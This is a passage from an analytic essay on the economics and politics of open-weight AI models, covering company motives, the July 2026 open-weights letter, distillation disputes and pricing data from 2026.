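Nvidia fits the theory best. Its Nemotron models are free, and it publishes much of their training data. TechRadar's *"Open innovation is the foundation of AI progress" says Jensen Huang* reports that when Nvidia launched Nemotron 3, it also bought SchedMD, which maintains Slurm, free software for scheduling work on large groups of chips. Nvidia therefore supplies both free models and free scheduling software to people who need its chips to run them.

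In September 2026, Nvidia agreed to buy Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models, for $12.93 billion. The year before, Hugging Face had turned down $500 million from Nvidia, reportedly because it did not want one dominant investor (Fortune, 2026). Estrada (2026) calculated that the price was about 86 times Hugging Face's annual revenue and concluded that Nvidia was paying mainly for a position at the centre of open-source AI. The price seems easier to justify for a company that earns money when people use models. Nvidia makes 56 cents of profit per dollar of sales, so about $23 billion of extra sales, or 5% of a year's revenue at its latest pace, would cover the purchase.

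Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, gave a different account in his announcement of the purchase, writing that the company would expand access to AI for developers and institutions. SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia’s Hugging Face deal is a bet on open models* (2026) reports that he also promised developers would not need Nvidia's chips to use the site. Axios' *Nvidia aims to broaden its AI dominance with Hugging Face deal* (2026) treats it as an open question whether Nvidia will still steer them towards its own products. Nvidia expects to complete the purchase in the first half of 2027.

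Nvidia's warnings to investors support the inference that it wants cheap models in order to sell chips. According to The Energy Mag's *NVIDIA Reaches $11.9 Billion Deal to Acquire AI Platform Hugging Face*, Nvidia listed government limits on open-source AI and on Chinese models among the risks to its business. Companies tend to list every risk they can think of, but Nvidia would have little reason to list limits on other companies' free models if those models did not help its sales.

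Nvidia may also have a defensive motive. In *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*, Artzi (2026) suggests that Nvidia benefits when many organisations train and run models and none is big enough to design its own chips. Large customers already design their own. Microsoft, for example, has announced a new chip for running models that will make it less dependent on Nvidia, according to Patience. Artzi is a Cornell professor who also works for Google DeepMind, whose parent company makes chips that compete with Nvidia's.

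#### Meta

In a 2024 essay, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said the company released its Llama models to avoid "locking into a competitor's closed ecosystem", according to TechRadar's *Mark Zuckerberg claims open-source is 'necessary for a positive AI future'*. Meta makes its money from advertising on services such as Instagram, and depending on a rival's model could leave it paying high prices or unable to build what it wanted. Zuckerberg added that releasing Llama did not undercut Meta's revenue, because Meta did not sell access to models.

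He kept that commitment only while it suited Meta. In July 2025 he wrote that the company would have to be careful about what it released openly, citing the risks of more powerful systems (Fortune, 2025). In April 2026 Meta released Muse Spark, its first model without open weights, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Muse Spark is its first frontier model*. Meta then opened its first paid service for developers with Muse Spark 1.1 (*Meta Sparks A Price War*), so it could no longer say that it did not sell access to its models.

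In August Meta returned to open weights with Muse Glimmer, a family of models small enough to run on a laptop. In an accompanying essay, *The Future is for Everyone*, Zuckerberg argued that spreading very powerful AI widely would stop a few companies or governments from controlling it. He wrote that most other labs build for companies and institutions, and that individuals would be better off if Meta led. This is an argument both for open access and for Meta winning the race. Nolan (2026), in *Meta launches new open-weight AI models*, inferred that Meta was trying to regain momentum after its recent models fell short of OpenAI's and Anthropic's, and to reassure investors.

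Meta combined the two approaches in October, releasing the closed Muse Wonder and then the open-weight Muse Spark Open. Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, called Muse Spark Open the most capable American open-weight model, according to AFP's *Meta Unveils New Open-Weight AI Model To Rival Chinese Competition* (2026). Patience points out that the free model will be good enough for many of the customers Meta needs for the closed one. Meta seems willing to lose those sales. It may have expected few such sales because it has no cloud business or corporate sales force, and it can still benefit if developers build on its technology.

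#### OpenAI

OpenAI made a similar pair of releases a year earlier, publishing gpt-oss on 5 August 2025 and GPT-5 two days later. Its gpt-oss announcement presented the open models as a complement to its paid ones and recommended the paid service to developers who wanted images, built-in tools and easy integration. OpenAI also wanted developers around the world to build on American technology. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, told CNBC that month that the world would otherwise build mostly on Chinese open models, and that this was a major factor in the decision to release gpt-oss.

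OpenAI says it released gpt-oss partly in response to competitors. The model also suits developers who would not or could not send OpenAI their data, as its closed flagship requires, which suggests that the company also wanted to keep a relationship with them.

#### The Chinese labs

DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, explained why the company releases its model weights in a 2024 interview with the Chinese business outlet 36Kr. He said that keeping a model closed gives a company only a temporary lead, because others will catch up. In his view, a company's lasting advantage is a team that learns quickly, and openness earns respect and attracts talented people. He described open source as more a matter of culture than of commerce. But he also said that DeepSeek was trying to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. Anyone who objects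 to OpenAI pursuing that goal has the same reason to object to DeepSeek pursuing it.

Alibaba has the clearest commercial reason to give away model weights because it runs China's largest cloud business. Its chairman, Joe Tsai, said in 2025 that opening Qwen would lead people to build more AI applications, which would bring business to its cloud. Alibaba still keeps Qwen4-Max closed.

Moonshot's motives are closer to those of a young company that needs attention. After the release of Kimi K2 in July 2025, one of its engineers, Justin Wong, wrote that a closed model would have attracted much less notice. He also valued help from outsiders, who had adapted K2 to Apple computers and compressed it within a day, work that Moonshot lacked the staff to do. He added that publishing the weights forced the team to improve the model itself, since they could not hide its faults behind other software.

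Z.ai, which makes the GLM models, was earning most of its revenue from installing models on customers' own machines when it prepared to list in Hong Kong in January 2026. These customers want a model they can control, and a free download lets them try one before paying for installation and support. The free models probably work as advertising for that business, though the revenue figures alone cannot prove it.

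Government support may also help explain why Chinese labs give models away. Artzi thinks China is probably supporting its open-model labs as it has supported other young industries, but he calls this speculation because outsiders cannot tell how much the labs depend on subsidies. If he is right, the labs can keep giving models away for longer than their own revenue would allow.

### The July 2026 letter and Anthropic's reply

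The companies' interests became public in July 2026. Moonshot's Kimi K3 had come close to matching the best American models, and Trump administration officials were reportedly considering restrictions on Chinese models. On 24 July, 25 organisations, including Nvidia, Meta, Microsoft, Hugging Face and Mozilla, signed NVIDIA's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a letter urging the US government not to restrict open weights too soon. The letter had 77 signatories within three days, according to PPC Land, and 235 by 2 August, according to Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026).

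The signatories argue that open models let organisations use AI without training their own model or paying frontier prices for every task. They expect this to increase competition, and they value the control customers gain over their data and models. They accept that nobody can recall weights after release, but believe that outside researchers can find and fix faults that a closed lab might miss. They want the government to give start-ups and researchers more access to computing power and to pay for shared datasets and tools.

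The letter's signatories want businesses to use cheap, specialised models for most work and keep "frontier-scale capability for genuine frontier problems", so they are not arguing for replacing frontier models. They also hope AI use will grow to billions of everyday tasks. Here the chip seller comes close to stating the complement strategy itself, and the letter offers little support to a boycotter who wants less AI development.

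Many of the letter's signatories earn money when others run models. The longer list on Microsoft's copy includes AMD, Intel, Amazon and the inference providers Fireworks AI, Baseten and Together AI. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* observed that how a company makes money can help predict its position.

That rule does not fit every company. OpenAI and Google mostly sell closed models, but both signed within days. Each already had open-weight models, and signing required little of them because they did not promise to release more. Mozilla, whose figures on open models appear throughout writing on this subject, also has an interest, though it does not sell chips or cloud services.

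Anthropic was the only frontier lab that declined to sign, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026). Some critics accused it of wanting a ban to protect its business. In a post published by Anthropic on 27 July, Dario Amodei denied ever having called for one. He described open-weight models without dangerous capabilities as "a public good" and agreed that they increase competition and give customers more control.

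Amodei disagreed with the signatories about safety. He does not accept that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop, or that wide access helps defenders more than attackers. He proposed three measures in place of a ban:

- stopping sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and acting against smuggling;
- acting against distillation on an industrial scale;
- testing every sufficiently capable model before release, whether open or closed.

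His main fear is that an authoritarian government will build the most powerful AI, whether or not it publishes the weights, so he would limit chips and distillation rather than downloads. Both limits would also help Anthropic commercially by slowing its Chinese competitors, even if that is not his purpose. Testing is harder to explain by self-interest, because Anthropic's own models would have to pass too.

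The critics were therefore wrong about the ban, at least going by Anthropic's public positions. A company's interest in a policy is also poor evidence about whether the policy is right. Nvidia would gain from free models whether or not they are as beneficial as the signatories claim, and Anthropic would gain from limits on distillation whether or not Amodei's fears are justified.

### What users give without paying

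In February 2024, Zuckerberg told investors some of the ways Meta benefits from people using its models for free. He said that outsiders check the models and make them cheaper to run, and that if their tools become an industry standard, Meta can easily use them in its own products. He added that openness helps the company recruit, because researchers like to publish their work. Most of these benefits come from users who share their work publicly, so a person running a model alone at home provides hardly any of them.

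#### Tools and fixes

Meta benefited from outside work on its models from the beginning. Volunteers wrote software to run its first Llama model on ordinary computers and found cheap ways to tune it. In a leaked memo from May 2023, a Google engineer warned that Meta had gained "an entire planet's worth of free labor."

Muse Spark Open now works with several programs that outsiders maintain, including vLLM, SGLang and llama.cpp, according to Mint's *Meta wants to challenge China's AI dominance*. Meta has also added code to SGLang that speeds up some calculations on Nvidia and AMD chips. A programmer who fixes a fault in SGLang may help Meta, but also helps everyone else who uses it, including Meta's competitors and people running a fully open model.

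#### Adoption figures

Hugging Face publishes a count of each model's recent downloads, which developers can cite to customers and investors as evidence of popularity. The data may soon be useful to Nvidia too. Gartner's *NVIDIA’s Hugging Face Acquisition Bets on Open Weights* (2026) advises companies to plan for their download records to become an asset of Nvidia's. A person can avoid adding to the count by copying the files from someone who already has them. However a person gets the weights, the developer cannot see how often that person uses the model afterwards unless the software running it reports this.

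Using a model through a shared service is more visible. OpenRouter, which passes customers' requests to many models, publishes rankings by use. Mozilla reports that in August 2026 an open model led these rankings by number of requests for the first time, when DeepSeek overtook Google. Eight of the top ten models by tokens had open weights, and Chinese labs had built seven of those eight. The rankings cover only OpenRouter's customers, but they attract publicity because few other companies release comparable figures.

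Fortune reports that the payments company Stripe bought OpenRouter, which connects users to open models, for more than $7 billion. That money went to OpenRouter's owners, not to model developers such as DeepSeek or Moonshot, but wide use of a model may also persuade investors to back its developer.

#### Standards, recruits and later sales

A model becomes a standard when people write software, guides and courses for it. A company that has built its service around Llama will find it easiest to move to Meta's next model, including a paid one. Companies speed up a model's adoption when they publicly announce that they use it. Harvey's switch to a model built on Kimi K3, for example, showed other companies that Kimi was good enough for legal work.

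Releasing weights can also help a company recruit. Researchers choose employers partly by reputation, and Liang believes they enjoy seeing others build on their work. One person's private use doesn't affect DeepSeek's reputation, though an article praising the model might improve it a little.

Free use can also lead to a purchase. Someone who likes Kimi but finds it slow at home may start paying Moonshot to run it. Unlike the other benefits, this is one users can largely avoid giving the company, by choosing an independent provider or accepting the slower speed.

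#### How much is the data worth?

Meta charges businesses less for its paid service if they let it keep and use their data. The investor Tomasz Tunguz calculated that a business processing a billion tokens a day would pay about $454,000 more a year, or $1.24 per million tokens, to stop Meta from doing so. That difference is a rough price for what people withhold when they run a model privately.

At that rate, a person who runs 10 million tokens a month through a model at home withholds about $12 worth of data from the developer each month. The estimate is uncertain because Meta may have set the low price partly to win customers, and it may value data from businesses more than data from individuals. But $12 is over half the price of a $20 subscription, so a free service that trains on its users' conversations may be taking valuable data from them.

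| What the user does | What the developer gains |
|---|---|
| Downloads the weights and uses them privately | One more download in a public count |
| Uses the model through an independent provider | A higher place in usage rankings, and possibly a fee from the provider |
| Praises the model or names it in public | Publicity, and a little help with recruiting |
| Publishes a fix, a tool or a tuned version | Free engineering work, which competitors can usually use too |
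| Uses the developer's own free service | A larger user count and, depending on the terms, data |
| Pays for the developer's own service | Money, evidence of demand for investors and, depending on the terms, data |

The argument that free users help the frontier race is therefore strong for a company that builds a product on Llama and advertises that it uses Llama, but very weak for someone who downloads Qwen once and never mentions it.

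### How much open models owe to closed ones

Someone who switches to an open model still relies on the frontier labs' research if its developer distilled a closed one.

In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, another Chinese lab, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed about 13 million of these to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Alibaba has denied similar accusations. In his July post, Amodei claimed that distillation can bring Chinese models to within a few months of the American frontier but cannot make them match or surpass it.

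Anthropic can see who uses its service, so it is well placed to detect suspicious accounts. But it cannot see how another lab uses the replies, and it has a commercial interest in making the accusation. OpenAI and Anthropic have both lobbied the American government for help against large-scale distillation, according to Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026). Critics say distillation is a normal part of AI development. Axios reports that they also question Anthropic's standing to complain, because it paid $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over pirated books.

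#### What experiments show

Experiments suggest that distillation can work very well for some skills. In 2025, DeepSeek's researchers trained a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters in two ways and tested it on problems from a difficult American school mathematics competition. The model solved 47% of them when it had practised by trial and error, and 72.6% when it had instead learned from about 800,000 examples, most of them written by DeepSeek's larger R1 model.

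*The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), an earlier study by Gudibande, Wallace, Snell and colleagues, found much less benefit from training open models on ChatGPT's answers. Human judges initially rated about 70% of the models' answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better. Closer testing showed that the models had mostly picked up ChatGPT's confident style and had improved little on tasks missing from the training examples. The researchers concluded that building a stronger base model would help more.

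The results differ partly because DeepSeek used many more examples of one kind of reasoning and started from a stronger model. Together, the results suggest that a lab can copy particular skills cheaply but first needs a good model of its own. They do not show how much any Chinese lab copied from Claude.

#### What outsiders can detect

In *Quantification of Large Language Model Distillation* (2025), Lee, Zhou, Ao and colleagues looked for traces of copying in finished models. They tried to make the models contradict themselves about who had built them, and measured how closely their answers resembled those of OpenAI's GPT models. Most well-known models, including closed ones, showed strong signs of distillation, but Claude, Gemini and ByteDance's Doubao showed fewer.

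Such traces can also appear by accident, because the web contains a lot of text by ChatGPT and any lab that trains on the web will absorb some of it. DeepSeek gave this explanation in its 2025 *Nature* paper on R1. It denied deliberately training on OpenAI's outputs but accepted that its web data contained many of them. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether such training was deliberate without seeing the training data. Artzi notes that experts also disagree about the latest accusations. Some doubt that the labs had enough time or that distillation works well enough, while others have found evidence of distillation.

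Many open models probably derive some of their abilities from closed ones, though nobody outside the labs can measure how much. The frontier labs earn very little from this. If each of the 16 million exchanges produced 2,000 tokens, the output would have cost about $640,000 at the $20 per million tokens that Anthropic now charges for Claude Opus 5.5, which is tiny compared with Anthropic's revenue.

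Artzi worries that if open models are distilled from closed ones, as has been claimed, they depend on closed labs to pay for expensive research, and it is unclear who would pay if those labs could not. A boycotter may not mind, since they want slower progress and would still have the models that already exist.

Companies also sometimes distill their own models. Meta made the open Muse Glimmer from its closed Muse Spark, and Google made Gemini 1.5 Flash from a larger model.

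### Models built for science and the public

Some developers, such as the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), have no closed flagship model to promote and sell no chips or cloud services. Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen founded Ai2 in 2014, and his estate has continued to fund it. Ai2 releases its Olmo models in full, including the training data, so that scientists can study how a language model learns. They can check, for example, whether an answer was already in the data or the model had to work it out.

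Wide use helps Ai2 win grants, but its success does not directly pay for a more powerful closed model. Atkinson (2025) recognises this difference in *Open Shouldn't Mean Exempt*, where he puts Ai2 and the research group EleutherAI in a "mostly open" category and Meta, Google and Alibaba in a "mostly closed" one.

Atkinson, who was a lawyer at Ai2 until January 2025, is nonetheless critical of both groups. He argues that non-profit developers compare their models with those of commercial companies and so feel the same pressure to be first and to cut corners. He also doubts that open models have weakened the largest companies. His criticism mainly concerns copyright and other harms, but it applies to the race too. When a non-profit lab publishes better training methods, frontier labs can use them as well.

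Nvidia committed $77 million of the $152 million promised to Ai2 in 2025. Nvidia has a good reason to fund models that complement its chips, since scientists who study Ai2's Olmo models need chips. Ai2 has also disclosed in its documentation that it used GPT-4o to write and judge some of its training examples.

Apertus, the Swiss public model, has less to do with the frontier race. The universities EPFL and ETH Zurich built it with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre and released it in September 2025 in versions with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. They trained it on text in more than 1,000 languages, including Swiss German and Romansh, and left out websites whose owners had asked AI developers not to use them. The Swiss state provides most of the funding, through the board that oversees the two universities and through the public supercomputer used for training.

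The Swiss government wants Apertus to build expertise at Swiss universities and to give Swiss companies and public bodies a model they can use without depending on foreign suppliers. Swisscom, a majority state-owned telecoms company, offers Apertus to its business customers. Anyone who uses or recommends Apertus helps justify more public spending on AI. Some of that spending goes to Nvidia, which made the more than 10,000 processors in the Swiss supercomputer.

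## Does competition from open-weight models slow frontier development or speed it up?

When a customer moves to a cheap open-weight model, a frontier lab loses that customer's payments and may have to lower its prices for the customers who stay. Open-weight models could therefore slow the race even if few people switch to them. But they could also speed it up, because a lab whose older models compete with free ones can charge a high price only for a better model.

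### The argument over Kimi K3

On 17 July 2026, the day after Moonshot announced Kimi K3, Dean Ball wrote on X that open-weight models are "inherently decelerationist" because they deter investment in AI (quoted in full in onusoz, 2026). Ball had advised the White House on AI policy and now leads OpenAI's work on strategic futures. He was surprised that people who want faster progress were celebrating models that he thought would slow it down. If he is right, people who want to slow the frontier race have a reason to use open-weight models.

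According to Chizhik (2026), in *The Cheap Model That Is Hampering AI Development*, Ball later accepted that open models spread capable AI about as quickly as closed ones do. But he thought they slow the development of better models, because few investors will pay billions for a training run if a free model soon matches the result. Neil Chilson, formerly of the US Federal Trade Commission, replied that using AI to solve real problems is also a kind of acceleration. His objection to Ball's choice of word is fair, but it doesn't address Ball's claim about frontier development.

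Ball's employer sells closed models, so he has an interest in the question. But Nathan Lambert, who used to work on the Allen Institute for AI's Olmo models and supports open weights, agreed with him about the economics. In Interconnects' *Kimi K3*, Lambert wrote that strong open models reduce closed labs' margins, which leaves less profit to reinvest. They also lower investors' long-run expectations for the labs, which makes it harder for the labs to raise money. He expected this to delay the most transformative models, but still expected OpenAI and Anthropic to be among the world's most valuable companies. He welcomed the delay because it would leave more time to solve the problems that new capabilities bring.

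Stout (2026) rejected Ball's argument in *Open Models, Closed Minds*. He reasoned that free substitutes pose little threat to the labs if customers keep paying for frontier capabilities, and that if customers switch, the frontier was not worth its price. He also pointed to Linux, a free operating system that does much of what Windows does. Companies still invested heavily in products built on Linux, including Android and cloud computing.

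This is a good defence of open models as a benefit to customers, but it partly supports Ball's prediction, because labs have less to spend on the frontier if customers switch. The Linux example also shows investment moving to products that use an operating system, which is different from investment in better operating systems. If AI followed the same path, money would move from training frontier models to building services on cheap ones.

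### How a price cut reaches the research budget

Suppose a lab sells a unit of service for $100 and spends $15 serving it, about Anthropic's average in the first half of 2026. The lab has $85 left for research and its other costs. If a cheap rival forces it to cut the price by 20%, it has $65 left. It must then sell about 31% more units (85/65 ≈ 1.31) to recover the original surplus.

The required increase depends heavily on serving cost. Dubach reports in *AI Models Are the New Rebar* that OpenAI's adjusted gross margin, the share of revenue left after the cost of serving customers, fell from 40% in 2024 to 33% in 2025. The table applies the same 20% price cut to that margin and to Anthropic's averages.

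| Serving cost per $100 of sales | Surplus before the cut | Surplus after the cut | Extra sales needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| $15 (Anthropic, first half of 2026) | $85 | $65 | 31% |
| $67 (OpenAI, 2025) | $33 | $13 | 154% |
| $88 (Anthropic, first half of 2025) | $12 | –$8 | No increase is enough |

Cheap rivals therefore threaten a lab with thin margins much more. But serving costs tend to fall. If Anthropic's fell from $15 to $10 per unit while it cut its price by 20%, from $100 to $80, it would keep $70 per unit and need only 21% more sales to make the same gross profit.

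Even if the lab makes up the money, it might have less computing power for research. Serving 31% more units takes roughly 31% more machines unless the lab finds a more efficient way to run the model, and a lab short of chips might have to take the machines from its researchers.

Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, doubts that labs will face both problems at once. In *Who's Afraid of Chinese Models?*, he argues that a shortage of computing power keeps prices high, because Anthropic and OpenAI cannot serve everyone who wants their models. Once they have enough computing power, he says, they will need to cut prices, but they will also be able to serve more customers.

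### When only a lead earns a premium

In 2023, a model as capable as GPT-4 cost $30 per million input tokens. Open-weight models now offer similar ability for well under a dollar, while the newest frontier models are still expensive, according to Vontobel's *Open vs. closed models* (2026). If a lab stopped improving its models, customers could soon get similar ones from open-weight competitors for almost nothing.

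Ball described this pressure a few weeks before his post about Kimi, in a passage quoted by Willison (2026). He wrote that a lab has only a few months after releasing a model before competitors catch up and margins shrink, so each week of delay reduces the time it has to profit from the model. He was complaining about government delays to releases, but the same reasoning gives a lab a motive to hurry.

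Competition can slow frontier development or speed it up. Suppose, for example, that a lab's current model brings in $400 million a month after serving costs. A new one would cost $1.5 billion to train and bring in $500 million a month.

If the lab has no rivals, the new model's income mostly replaces income from the old one. The lab gains only $100 million a month, so it takes 15 months to recover the training cost and has little reason to rush.

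Now suppose free models have caught up with the old model, so it no longer earns anything. They will catch up with the new one in four months. The new model adds the full $500 million a month, so it pays for itself in three months and earns a $500 million profit by the end of the fourth, which gives the lab a strong reason to train it quickly.

If free models catch up in only two months, the new model earns $1 billion and the lab loses $500 million. Even if the lab still wants to be ahead, it would have to find a cheaper way to train its models or improve them less often.

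The first part of the example illustrates the replacement effect, which is based on an argument Kenneth Arrow made in 1962. A monopolist gains less from an invention than a newcomer would, because the invention replaces profits the monopolist already earns. Richard Gilbert and David Newbery showed in 1982 that a monopolist can still have the stronger motive to invent if a newcomer would otherwise make the invention and take its customers. Both arguments suggest that free models give an established developer reason to move faster, because they remove its existing profits and threaten its future ones.

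Open development can also help frontier labs directly by giving them ideas. Lambert describes how a more efficient method for processing long texts spread from academic work in late 2024 to leading models by mid-2026. Moonshot used a version of this method in Kimi K3, and says the model turns computing power into ability about 2.5 times as efficiently as Kimi K2 did. Closed labs can use published methods too. But this benefit comes mainly from papers and code, which a developer could publish separately from the weights.

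### What economists have found in other industries

*Competition and Innovation* (Aghion, Bloom, Blundell and colleagues, 2005) combines the two effects in one model. In industries where firms have equally good technology, more competition lowers their profits while they are level, so getting ahead becomes more valuable and they innovate more. In industries where one firm leads, more competition lowers what the lagging firm would earn by catching up, so it innovates less.

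The effect of more competition on innovation depends on how much competition there already is. When competition is weak, firms are comfortable sharing a market and in many industries they stay level with each other, so more competition mostly speeds innovation. When competition is strong, level firms quickly try to get ahead of each other, so most industries end up with a leader and a laggard, and more competition mostly discourages the laggards from innovating. As competition increases, innovation therefore rises and then falls, following an upside-down U.

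The researchers found this pattern among 311 companies listed in London, in 17 industries, from 1973 to 1994. They measured innovation by American patents, giving more weight to those that later patents cited often. They measured competition by subtracting the average profit margin, after financing costs, from 1, so a score of 1 means firms make no profit beyond those costs. Innovation peaked at a score of about 0.95. To separate the effect of competition on innovation from the effect of innovation on competition, they used policy changes such as the Thatcher government's privatisations and the creation of the European single market.

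It is hard to tell where a frontier lab would fall on this curve. Anthropic keeps $85 of every $100 of revenue after serving costs, which suggests that it faces little competition. But after research and all other operating costs, it lost $4 for every $100 of revenue in the first half of 2026. That gives a score of about 1.04, where 1 means competition leaves no profit. Anthropic could therefore be on either side of the peak, depending on whether research counts as a cost of competing or as an investment in growth.

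The model also fits open-weight developers badly because it assumes that a laggard innovates to earn profits in the market where it competes. Nvidia and Alibaba can earn their return on chips and servers, so low prices for AI models do not discourage them in the same way. Patents are also a poor measure of progress at labs that keep many of their methods secret. In 2013, Aamir Hashmi repeated the analysis with American manufacturers and found instead that competition slightly reduced innovation.

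Computer processors offer a closer comparison. In *Does AMD Spur Intel to Innovate More?* (2011), Ronald Goettler and Brett Gordon estimated that Intel's products would have improved 4.2% faster if its rival AMD had not existed, although higher prices would have cost buyers $12 billion a year. Even without a rival, Intel would have had to keep improving, because people who already owned a processor would not replace it with one that was no better. A downloaded open-weight model also keeps working. If Moonshot stopped releasing its Kimi models, frontier labs would still have to outdo the existing ones to win over the people who have them.

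*Open Sourcing GPTs* (2025), an economics paper that models the AI market, finds that both small and large firms may profit from building new models when the available open ones are mediocre, but only larger firms are likely to when the open ones are good. Open weights might then reduce the number of companies in the race without slowing its leaders. But free models also make it cheaper to enter. Thinking Machines, an American start-up, used Chinese models to help train its own, according to Stratechery.

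### Many tokens, less money

Vercel, a company that helps developers run applications, operates a gateway that lets them send requests to hundreds of models. Open-weight models handled 7% of the gateway's tokens at the end of 2025 and more than 71% in September 2026, according to the investment newsletter Banyan Hill. They accounted for only about 23% of estimated spending that month.

The change was fastest in the second half of the year. The table combines Banyan Hill's September figures with those in Vercel's *Open-weight models surge to 29% of volume, price per token flattens* (2026) and *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026).

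| Month in 2026 | Open-weight share of tokens | Open-weight share of spending |
|---|---|---|
| April | 11% | Under 4% |
| June | 29% | Just under 4% |
| July | 36% | 8.6% |
| September | Over 71% | About 23% |

The margin argument depends more on spending than on token counts. In the September figures, the average open-weight token cost about an eighth as much as the average closed-model token. A company that moves millions of simple requests to DeepSeek can therefore raise the open-weight share of tokens substantially while taking little revenue from a frontier lab.

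Frontier labs can earn more even when their share of spending falls. The four largest took 95% of spending on Vercel's gateway in June and 89% in July, but total spending grew by 37%, so those labs received about 28% more. Closed models' share then fell from 91% in July to 77% in September. If Vercel counted July and September in the same way, total spending had to grow by 19% over August and September, just over half of July's growth, for closed models to earn as much in September as in July.

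These calculations cannot show how much closed labs would have earned without open competition. Some of the work sent to DeepSeek might otherwise have gone to Claude, and some might not have been done at all because it would have been too expensive. Vercel describes demand for Kimi K3 as new because the older Kimi models lost little traffic when it arrived. That shows K3 did not merely replace other Kimi models, but customers could still have moved to it from closed labs.

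The shift in spending toward more expensive open-weight models should worry frontier labs. Until June, most of the growth in open-weight spending came from very cheap models such as DeepSeek's. In July, all of it came from Moonshot and Z.ai, whose newest models cost more than 11 times as much per token as DeepSeek's. Vercel's customers were starting to use open models for long, difficult tasks that had been profitable for closed labs.

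#### Who is missing from the figures

OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, shows a similar shift in use. In *The Thriving Ecosystem of Open Models*, Tunguz calculated that open-weight models handled 69.1% of the tokens he could attribute to either an open or a closed model, though he noted that OpenRouter is not the whole AI economy. According to whoisnnamdi in *Tokens Aren't Fungible*, an earlier economics paper, *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, had found that open models consistently handled less than 30% of tokens, even though they cost about 90% less at the same measured intelligence. Buyers evidently cared about things that intelligence tests do not measure, though price seems to matter more to them now.

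Data from Ramp, which manages companies' expenses, suggests a much smaller shift. Its lead economist, Ara Kharazian, told Kulp in August that business spending on open-weight models was growing at a "marginal but meaningful" rate. Spending rose when a new Chinese model attracted attention, but not by enough to threaten frontier labs' dominance.

| Source | Whom or what it leaves out |
|---|---|
| Vercel | Companies that buy directly from a lab or cloud company, people with chatbot subscriptions, and anyone who runs a model on their own machines |
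| OpenRouter | The same groups; its users are mostly developers who can switch models easily |
| Ramp | Consumers, businesses that do not use Ramp, and open models run on a company's own or rented machines, which would appear as spending on hardware or cloud services |

Vercel and OpenRouter probably overstate how quickly the wider market is moving, because people choose these services partly to switch between models. Ramp may understate it, because a free download leaves no payment to record. Vercel also values every request at the published price, so its figures don't reflect the discounts that large customers negotiate. Vercel's monthly reports count only four open-weight labs, which leaves out open models from companies such as Google and Alibaba.

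None of these sources measures the effect on prices directly. As Patience observes, open-weight models can limit what labs charge without winning much of the market. For example, a bank that never switches from Claude can still use the price of Kimi to bargain with Anthropic.

### The price cuts of 2026

In June, before Kimi K3 was released, Hindustan Times carried a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI was considering drastic price cuts. OpenAI then cut the price of its small model, Luna, by 80% in July. Anthropic cut the price of Claude Opus by 20% in September. In November, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra for 20% less than it had charged for the first GPT-6 Astra.

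The largest cut was therefore on the small model, where open-weight competition is strongest. TechCentral.ie says the fivefold cut applied to one of OpenAI's flagship models, which makes it look as if the price war lowered frontier prices more than it did. If Luna had cost $15 to serve per $100 of sales, an 80% cut would have reduced the surplus from $85 to $5, and OpenAI would have needed to sell 17 times as much to keep the same surplus. It more likely made the cut because Luna had become very cheap to run, or because it would rather lose money on Luna than lose the customers.

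Open-weight models only partly explain the price cuts. The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI expected Anthropic to lower its prices too and wanted to act first. OpenAI believed it would have an advantage in a price war because it had secured computing power when it was cheaper. Frontier labs would probably have cut some prices to compete with each other even without open-weight models.

Customers can also lower their bills without any change in list prices. The average price per token on Vercel's gateway fell by 13.6% in July, entirely because customers moved work to cheaper models. Closed labs kept some of that work. The average price of an OpenAI token fell by 42%, mainly because customers used much more GPT-5-Nano, one of its cheapest models. Meanwhile, Anthropic's tokens went from 3.4 to 4.4 times the average price of other labs' tokens.

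#### Are closed models now the better value?

By the end of October, closed models had regained the lead from open-weight models at many low prices, according to *Closed AI models now dominate the price-performance frontier* (2026) by the data company Village. Village identified the most capable model available at each of 201 budgets, which ranged from 1% of the cost of a task with GPT-5 to three times that cost. An open-weight model came first at 41% of the budgets in June but only 3% in October. GPT-6 Luna, GPT-6.1 Terra and Claude Haiku 5.5 accounted for much of the change.

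The result is plausible but easy to read too much into. A budget counts as a win for a closed model even if the best open one is only slightly worse, and a budget that hardly anyone uses counts as much as a popular one. Village spaced the budgets so that each was a fixed percentage above the last, which gives cheap tasks a large share of the total. When it extended the range to include both cheaper and more expensive tasks, the open-weight share rose to 16%. Village also used hosted-service prices, so a company that runs an open model on its own machines, and keeps them busy, may get better value than the study suggests.

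Village's history shows that the lead can change quickly between open and closed models. Open models were the best choice at 52% of budgets in September 2025. That share fell as closed labs released cheaper models, recovered in the spring of 2026 and fell again in the autumn. A buyer who chose on price alone would have switched back and forth between open and closed labs.

This pattern suggests that open-weight competition has sped up the development of cheap models. Some of that work may take away from frontier research, because the same engineers and chips could have gone into a larger model. But a more efficient model also frees chips for research, and methods that make a small model cheaper can help with a large one. Open-weight competition may therefore slow frontier development less than the price cuts suggest.

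### Anthropic's slower summer

Anthropic's revenue grew by about 145% from the first quarter of 2026 to the second, then by 45% from the second to the third. Growth slowed just as open models spread across Vercel's gateway, which could look like evidence for the margin argument.

Much of the slowdown in Anthropic's percentage growth comes from its larger revenue base. Revenue was about $4.7 billion in the first quarter, $11.6 billion in the second and $16.8 billion in the third. If Anthropic had added the same $6.9 billion in the third quarter as in the second, growth would still have fallen to 59%. The drop in added revenue, from $6.9 billion to $5.2 billion, needs another explanation.

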